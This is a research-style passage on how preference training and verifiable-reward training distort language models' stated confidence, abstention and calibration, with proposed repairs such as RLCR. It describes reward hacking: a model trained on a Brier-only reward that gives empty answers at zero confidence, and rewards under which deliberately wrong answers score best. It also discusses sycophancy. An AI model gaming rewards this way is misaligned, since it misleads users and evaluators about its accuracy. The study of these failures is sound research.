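When developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons, the loss on each pair of replies is

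−log σ(*R*₁ − *R*₂),

where *R*₁ is the score of the preferred reply, *R*₂ is the score of the other, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts this preference with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

The reward model's loss, like the DPO loss, is a strictly proper scoring rule for predicting which reply a rater prefers. It contains no term that compares a stated confidence with the outcome. The reward model treats "Confidence: 9" like any other text in the reply that may correlate with being preferred.

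Suppose the resulting reward is *a* + *ks*, where *a* depends on the answer, *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *k* is positive. The reward then rises with *s* at the same rate however likely the answer is to be right, so the optimal report is always 1, which carries no information about accuracy. If the reward also includes a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference model, training instead multiplies the probability of each stated confidence by a factor that grows exponentially with *s*. With *k* = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds of stating 100% instead of 50% increase by a factor of about 148.

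Preference training can penalize hedging even if raters don't care about confidence. Suppose direct replies are right 70% of the time and hedged ones 40%, and raters choose the correct reply, or choose at random if both are right or both wrong. They will prefer the direct reply in 65% of pairs with one of each. A reward model that can't check the facts lowers its loss by giving hedged replies lower scores, and the language model can then get a higher reward by dropping its hedges without becoming more accurate.

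### The same reply with a different number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias directly. They took pairs of preferred and rejected replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. A prompt explained the scale. The test had four conditions:

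| Replies compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected replies, no confidence scores | The preferred reply usually won |
| Preferred reply with a low score, rejected reply with a high one | The rejected reply won much more often |
| Preferred reply with a high score and with a low one | The high score usually won |
| Rejected reply with a high score and with a low one | The high score usually won |

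The last condition is the most revealing because a reward model that favoured justified confidence would prefer the low confidence score for a bad reply. Leng and colleagues mainly tested ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 7B, which can also serve as a reward model because it was trained with DPO. They found the same bias, in varying strength, in every other reward model they tried. The bias was weaker without the prompt that explained the confidence scale.

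### Hedged answers

Most replies express doubt in words instead of numbers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

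Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias without retraining. A reward model represents each reply as a long list of numbers before scoring it. They computed the average difference between the lists for hedged and direct answers, and subtracted that component from every reply's list. The reward models then tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

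They also repeated Leng's test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. It ranged from about 0 to 0.35, so some recent reward models favour confidence more when it is justified. Removing the components for the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preference for confidence was evidently informative. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still lists confidence among the superficial features that reward models can favour.

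Language models that grade other models' answers can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty? (2024)* had Llama 3 8B mark answers against a reference. Of 844 GPT-4 answers that people had judged correct, the model accepted 95% when the answers were unhedged and 48% after the experimenters added expressions of doubt. The 70-billion-parameter version's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 92%.

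The evidence on human raters is less clear. *The Polite Liar* (2025) states the common view that raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty. But the human judges in the 2024 study marked answers on correctness, regardless of hedging. That is a narrower task than choosing the better of two replies, where raters may still penalise hedging. The earlier calculation shows that a reward model could learn the bias whether or not raters have it.

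### Stated confidence before and after training

To see whether the bias carries over to the language model, Leng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF using PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models stated a fairly wide range of confidence scores before this training and mostly scores near the top of the scale after it. The same pattern appeared on five other tests.

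Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO also worsened ECE, but their results for Llama 3 8B are more mixed. When the model answered without reasoning first, ECE fell on four of the six tests. In this version of PPO, the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model rarely scored replies that contained one. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the same reward model scored the replies. ECE then rose above its original level on five of the six tests.

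Changes in accuracy hide part of the effect. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives these estimates:

| Test | ECE before, after PPO, and after PPO with confidence prompts | Estimated average confidence in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208, 0.173, 0.222 | 93%, 94%, 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461, 0.425, 0.548 | 87%, 89%, 99% |
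| Professional exams from MMLU | 0.431, 0.408, 0.495 | 91%, 91%, 100% |
| GSM8K | 0.861, 0.884, 0.895 | 98%, 99%, 100% |

Ordinary PPO raised confidence slightly, but on three of these tests accuracy rose more, so ECE fell. When the reward model could score stated confidence, the language model almost always claimed near-certainty. On GSM8K its accuracy was 10.5%, its ECE was 0.895 and its AUROC was exactly 0.5. With that accuracy, stating full confidence in every answer would give the same ECE and AUROC. The model's stated confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, as expected when the reward rises with *s*.

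### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to remove the incentive, neither of which needs new human labels. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on confidence-labelled copies of existing pairs. Each reply appears once with a random high score and once with a random low one, and the loss is

−log σ(*R*(preferred, high) − *R*(preferred, low)) − log σ(*R*(rejected, low) − *R*(rejected, high)).

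The reward model therefore learns to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Where the datasets provided scores, Leng and colleagues used pairs with a large difference in quality, because two replies that reach the same mathematical answer by different methods shouldn't get opposite confidence labels.

PPO-C keeps the old reward model but changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from a reply, obtains the score *r* for what is left, and pays

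*r* + *w*(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5),

where *m* is a running average of recent scores and *w* is set to 2. High confidence earns a bonus on a reply that scores above the average and a penalty on one that scores below it.

The table gives the ECE for Llama 3 8B answering directly, with accuracy in brackets:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 (11%) | 0.839 (12%) | 0.803 (10%) |
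| SciQ (school science) | 0.068 (91%) | 0.027 (90%) | 0.032 (91%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 (76%) | 0.121 (77%) | 0.046 (77%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 (47%) | 0.399 (47%) | 0.349 (45%) |
| Object counting | 0.508 (49%) | 0.479 (51%) | 0.441 (51%) |
| Professional exams | 0.408 (50%) | 0.385 (50%) | 0.332 (48%) |

Both methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, lowered ECE on every test with little change in accuracy, though the model remained badly overconfident on the harder tests. Conversation quality hardly suffered. On MT-Bench, which grades replies out of 10, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. Combining the two methods worked no better than using one.

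### Neither repair is a proper score

The PPO-C reward is linear in *s*, like the absolute-error penalty, so it is always highest at one end of the scale. Suppose the running average is 1, and a reply has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, for an expected score of 1.8. The expected reward is 1.96 if the model states 60% confidence and 2.6 if it states 100%. Full confidence is the best report whenever the chance of the high score is above one third, and zero confidence is best below that. Because this cut-off depends on the running average, the reward favours high confidence on an easy prompt where most replies score well, even for a reply that is probably wrong.

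The loss in PPO-M is a proper score for whether a reply is the preferred one in its pair, not for whether it is correct. If a fraction *c* of replies of a certain kind are preferred, the loss on them is lowest when the reward gap between high and low confidence equals the log-odds of being preferred, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). This gap is positive whenever *c* is above one half, so the language model gets the most reward by stating high confidence whether *c* is 0.55 or 0.95. The random confidence labels also do not train the reward model to distinguish a 7 from a 10, and they never include 4, 5 or 6.

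At the optimum, both fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, would leave the model with little more than a choice between "high" and "low". Calibration can still improve because training stops well short of the optimum. The model starts out overconfident, and one pass through about 20,000 prompts lowers its confidence somewhat. Much of the gain seems to come from this lower average confidence. On TruthfulQA, the model trained with ordinary PPO tended to give a score of 10, and the one trained with PPO-M tended to give 9. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE to 0.046, but AUROC was 0.58, about the same as before any preference training (0.59).

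Adding the confidence-labelled pairs to the DPO loss for Mistral-7B did improve the ranking. Leng and colleagues found that AUROC rose on all six tests when the model answered directly. On SciQ it rose from 0.58 to 0.72, although ECE got slightly worse, from 0.085 to 0.097.

### When stated confidence is the better measure

An earlier and widely cited result seems to contradict Leng's. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied five preference-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions of fact. They estimated answer probability from ten sampled replies, and compared it with the probability the model stated when asked. They also tried asking for four guesses with a probability for each, because people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Some of the resulting ECEs were:

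| Model and test | Answer probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than answer probability, especially when models gave four guesses, but it didn't always rank answers better. Tian and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the TriviaQA questions it was most confident about. When models gave one guess, stated confidence did worse than answer probability on this measure for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2.

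The two findings are compatible because Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence in the same trained model, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training. Suppose training raises the ECE of answer probability from 0.05 to 0.30 and that of stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.20. Stated confidence is then worse calibrated than it was before training, which fits Leng and colleagues' account, but better calibrated than answer probability, as Tian and colleagues found.

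Ordinary preference training may well do more damage to answer probability than to stated confidence. It acts on the answer in every reply, but Leng and colleagues note that the usual data rarely include requests for a confidence score. That would also explain why ordinary PPO changed stated confidence so little in their experiments. But Tian's result doesn't extend to every model. In the small open models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on a hard exam, stated confidence was far worse than answer probability.

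### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If raters reward agreement, a model may learn sycophancy, which means endorsing whatever the user believes. In an experiment published in April 2026, Sahoo tested whether sycophancy harms the calibration of answer probabilities, using three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, and another was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The third was trained on the same questions, but with the user suggesting a wrong answer. It received 1 point for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything else. Words such as "definitely" could add up to 0.5.

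Sahoo then tested each version on 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects, and recalibrated it by fitting a 20-parameter correction to 200 of the questions and testing it on the other 800:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.060 |
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.037 |
| Sycophantic reward | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.042 |

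The sycophantic version had the highest ECE, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38 against the untrained version and 0.41 against the one trained on correct answers). Sahoo estimates that detecting an effect this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, or a stronger training signal. Qwen3-8B was also hard to make sycophantic. Before training, it corrected the user's wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts.

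Sahoo suggests that the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 after recalibration is an effect of the sycophantic reward that the correction couldn't remove. There is little support for this, since the version with no further training still had the largest error after recalibration. When Sahoo fitted the correction to only 50 questions, the sycophantic version had a lower ECE than the one trained on correct answers (0.077 against 0.108). Sahoo also measured only the probabilities of the four answer options, so the results don't show whether rewarding words like "definitely" changed the confidence the model states.

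## Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

Preference training rewards replies that raters like, whether or not they are true. For many maths problems and programming tasks, a computer can check the answer instead, by comparing it with a known solution or running the code. Developers can then give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is a standard way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reward now depends on whether the answer is correct, but it still gives the model no incentive to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy.

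### The optimal answer probability is always 1

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that answer *i* is right, given everything the model can tell about the question, and πᵢ the probability that the model gives that answer. The expected reward is

∑πᵢ*p*ᵢ,

which is a weighted average of the chances of being right. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so the model does best by always giving the likeliest answer.

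Suppose only two answers are possible. A model whose answer probabilities matched the true ones would be perfectly calibrated, but it would earn less than a model that always gave the likelier answer:

| Chance that the likelier answer is right | Expected reward, matching that chance | Expected reward, always giving that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 80% | 0.680 | 0.800 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 0.990 |

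The optimal answer probability is 1 in every row, so it no longer distinguishes an answer that is about 50% likely to be correct from one that is almost certain to be. The weather forecaster had the same incentive when her employer paid her in proportion to the probability she had assigned to the actual outcome.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for whole replies, including the reasoning. The paper states that the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct reply, but its proof also shows that any mixture of correct replies earns the same reward. A model can therefore be optimal and still use several lines of reasoning to reach the same answer.

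Ma and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which preference training uses. Such a penalty would preserve some information about how likely each answer is to be right. For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the penalty's weight β is 0.1. The optimal probability for the answer that is more often right is then 0.55 if it is right 51% of the time and above 0.999 if it is right 99% of the time.

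Stopping training early also helps. If training adjusts the log-odds of the two answers, the slope of the expected reward is π(1 − π)(2*p* − 1), where π is the model's current probability for the likelier answer and *p* is the chance that this answer is right. From the same starting point, the push towards certainty is 49 times stronger when *p* is 0.99 than when it is 0.51, so a model that hasn't reached the optimum may still be more confident where it is more often right.

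### Stated confidence earns nothing

Suppose the model adds "80% sure" after its answer. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the expected reward is *p* whether the model states 0%, 80% or 100%. Like the forecaster's fixed fee, this reward is proper but not strictly proper.

This differs from the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested, which favoured high confidence scores. A correctness-only reward pushes stated confidence in no particular direction. It can still drift, because training changes weights that also produce the confidence statement, and the reward won't correct any drift. (If the model expresses doubt before it answers, and the doubt makes it check its work, the reward can encourage that doubt. But it does so because checking raises accuracy, not because the doubt was justified.)

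### What happened to Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Over about 120 training steps, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence scores also moved closer together, with their variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

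This confidence is computed from the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, not just those in the final answer. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of those probabilities. But a product over hundreds of tokens would rarely reach 0.88, so they presumably averaged in some way.

They also measured stated confidence, by asking for a number after the answer. The results below are averages over five sets of competition and other maths problems. "Overconfidence" is their version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

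| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

For token probabilities, ECE improved while overconfidence got worse. As with ordinary PPO, a rise in accuracy can lower ECE even as confidence grows. For example, if training raises an overconfident model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.85 and its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.60, ECE falls from 0.31 to 0.25. A user who gets one of the remaining wrong answers may be worse off than before, because the model may be more confident in it.

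By the paper's formula, overconfidence can never exceed ECE, yet after training the reported overconfidence is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The overconfidence figure is probably the average gap among predictions in the overconfident bins alone. If so, predictions in those bins became more overconfident, but there may also be fewer of them. An average confidence of 0.98 with an accuracy of 60.4% would also make ECE at least 0.376, so the confidence figures must come from different replies or a different calculation. The run is therefore better evidence that confidence rose than of how much calibration worsened.

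The AUROC of token probabilities fell modestly, and they still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, as one would expect if training stopped short of the optimum. The AUROC of stated confidence ended close to chance, much like that of the model Damani and colleagues trained with a correctness-only reward. However, the model's stated confidence did not become more inflated. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, while accuracy rose by 11 percentage points.

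The linear reward explains why a model becomes certain of its answers to training questions. That certainty is often justified, because the model has learned to solve those questions. Ma and colleagues argue that the certainty then spreads to similar questions. A small change to a maths problem can change the right answer completely, but it barely changes the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, so the model stays nearly certain of an answer that may now be wrong.

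### Why tests reward guessing

A correctness-only reward also discourages a model from expressing uncertainty by saying "I don't know", because that response earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random guess still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining to answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Some are expected after pretraining, because a model can't work out arbitrary facts it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model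 will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but that would lower its score on most tests.

If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and at least one possible answer is right, then some answer must have a probability above zero, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Giving that answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. The argument is that because developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, they end up selecting models that guess.

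On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, but it answered only 20.8% incorrectly because it declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the preprint, adds that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. The paper's causal claim is indirect, and neither the preprint nor the *Nature* version measures the effect by training models under different scoring rules. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described his work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version includes experiments, but they are about how scoring rules rank models and methods.

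### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose starts with an old idea from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when *p* exceeds a chosen threshold *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, which gives

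*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

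The penalty removes the incentive to guess wildly, but a single threshold reveals little about the model's confidence. With *t* = 0.75, the best response is the same at 76% as at 99%. Asking each question at many thresholds reveals more. Suppose the examiner gives *t* points for abstaining, draws *t* evenly from 0 to 1, and tells the model its value. If a model answers whenever *t* is below *q*, its average score is

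½[1 + *y* − (*q* − *y*)²],

where *y* is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The last term is the Brier score, so for any given answer the best cut-off *q* is the true probability that it is right.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold or penalty stated in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini adjusted in this way. When told that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% with the same instruction.

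They also tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice, then compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the average score on SimpleQA without the check and with it:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
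| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models but raised their scores when errors carried a stated penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. Stating the scoring rule is therefore not enough if a model's estimate of its own chance of being right is inaccurate.

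### Changing the benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

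Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead suggest leaving the main score alone and having every benchmark report a calibration score beside it. They would have reviewers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method, and they consider this proposal compatible with penalizing errors.

The two proposals measure different things. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. Withholding an answer may be better for users who ignore low-confidence warnings. But a test with one penalty can't show whether the answers a model gives with 76% confidence are actually right 99% of the time, which a calibration score would show. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and that dividing replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out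 phrases like "I would guess".

### The same model before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a correctness-only reward discourages abstention, in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths, and tested them on unanswerable questions before and after this training. Many of the questions were maths problems from which another model had removed a necessary fact. In one, a number is missing from a list of consecutive integers, but the problem no longer says where the list starts. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and confidently worked out an answer.

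Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But after training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of maths problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The refusal rate on the same set rose to about 80% or more for three of the models, but to only 4% for the smallest. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few percentage points, for example from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

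The new reward still favours guessing on questions that are hard but answerable. A model does best to refuse only when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. If the question has a 5% chance of being unanswerable and the answer has a 10% chance of being right, the model should guess, even though the guess will be wrong 90% of the time. The training also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as models learning to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were about maths, so the models may simply have learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question.

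*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with questions that had false premises, missing details or no known answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, and larger models did little better than small ones. This supports the finding of Shi and colleagues on a wider range of questions, but fine-tuning for reasoning can also include imitating worked solutions, so the reward may not be the only cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. Rewarding only correct answers would produce this pattern, because it gives no reward for reporting that a problem has no solution.

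### Comparisons between different models

Results from comparisons between unrelated models are more mixed. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) asked 57 models about 200 invented microbe species and allowed them to reply "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both reasoning models, rejected 97.5% and 96% of the invented names.

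Such models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the results can't isolate the effect of the reward. They do show that a reasoning model can learn to decline some questions. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also among the models that scored below zero on SimpleQA when the scoring deducted 3 points per error. It may be easier for a model to recognise that a species doesn't exist than that a partly learned date is probably wrong.

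## Rewarding correctness and stated confidence together

A correctness-only reward is the same whatever confidence a model states. An obvious remedy is to score the stated confidence too, with a proper scoring rule, but this guarantees honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the event being forecast. A language model produces the answer as well as the confidence, so it can always give an answer that is sure to be wrong.

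### Perfect scores for wrong answers

If the only reward is the negative of the Brier score, a model can get the maximum reward by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward is −(*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For any given answer, the best report is the true probability *p* that the answer is right, which gives an average reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.16 when *p* is 0.8. But a model that names Paris as the capital of Japan and states 0% confidence gets 0, the maximum. The log score also makes the true probability the best report for a given answer, and it has the same weakness.

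Damani and colleagues produced such a model by taking a 7-billion-parameter model that correctness-only training had made fairly accurate and training it further on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers to every question, with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

Their solution, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), keeps the reward for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score:

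*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², so the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²

= *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Once the model has chosen an answer, its best report is *q* = *p*, which earns an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honest attempt earns 0.64 on average when *p* is 0.8 and 0.04 when *p* is 0.2, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, the reward is the same as the average score on a test whose abstention threshold varies evenly from 0 to 1.

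The optimal answers are the same as under a correctness-only reward, so in theory training for calibration does not reduce accuracy. The optimal probability of giving that answer is still 1, so this probability is no more informative than before, but the model's stated confidence is now more informative.

### Results on HotpotQA and other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies several paragraphs and asks questions that require facts from two of them. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then a confidence. The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six other datasets:

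| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it elsewhere, while accuracy stayed similar. However, Ma and colleagues report that rewards of this kind lower accuracy.

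Correctness-only training improved ECE on HotpotQA but worsened it on the other datasets. The model's average stated confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, appears to have risen from about 93% to 100% in both cases. Accuracy, however, rose by 23 percentage points on HotpotQA and hardly changed elsewhere.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the correctness-only model never had to state a confidence in training. The experimenters got one by adding a sentence to the end of its reply. To see how much the written analysis mattered, they also tested the correctness-only model with the analysis and the RLCR model without it. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.34 and the RLCR model 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

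The method also worked on other models and subjects, though not equally well. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 when trained with the combined reward and 0.38 when trained on correctness only. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems instead, its ECE on maths was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness only, and accuracy was almost the same.

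The averages over other datasets hide some failures. On CommonsenseQA, both trained models were right about 91% of the time, but ECE was 0.30 for the RLCR model, trained with the combined reward, and 0.09 for the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, which was close to its accuracy on this easy dataset. The RLCR model was badly underconfident, averaging roughly 61%, though its confidence still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right only 12% of the time but its confidence averaged about 46%. Its confidence varied much less between the two datasets than its accuracy did, as if it had partly learned a typical level for its training questions.

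Stated confidence can also be checked without knowing the right answers. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question across repeated samples, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's confidences added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but often to more on unfamiliar datasets. The model trained only for correctness had totals further above 100%.

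### Which combined rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues analyse every reward that pays *f*(*q*) for a right answer and *g*(*q*) for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** stating a higher confidence earns more if the answer is right and less if it is wrong.
- **Proper scoring:** for any given answer, the true probability is the best report.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

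The third condition matters because a model can always lower its chance of being right by sometimes answering with gibberish. If a lower chance ever led to a higher reward, the model could gain by making its answers worse. Tan and colleagues call a reward that allows this "hackable".

Their main theorem reduces the conditions to a short test, which applies when *f* and *g* are smooth. There must be a function *h* with

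*h*(*q*) = *f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) = *g*′(*q*)/*q*,

and *h* must never be positive. As *q* approaches 0, *f* must also be at least as large as *g*. If *h* is always negative, all three conditions hold strictly.

The first part of the test ensures honesty. The slope of the expected reward in *q* is (*q* − *p*)*h*(*q*), so when *h* is negative the reward rises until *q* reaches *p* and then falls. The second part ensures effort. The expected reward for honest reporting rises with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. The gap between *f* and *g* is smallest at zero confidence, because *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, so this condition only needs to be checked there.

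RLCR passes, but only just. At zero confidence, a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to put more emphasis on calibration, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails the test. The honest reward is then

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p*² − *p*,

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On a question the model would get right 40% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, so the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose and state zero confidence. The doubled penalty is still strictly proper for any given answer, so a calculation that holds the answer fixed would miss the problem.

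The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rewards. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all of them:

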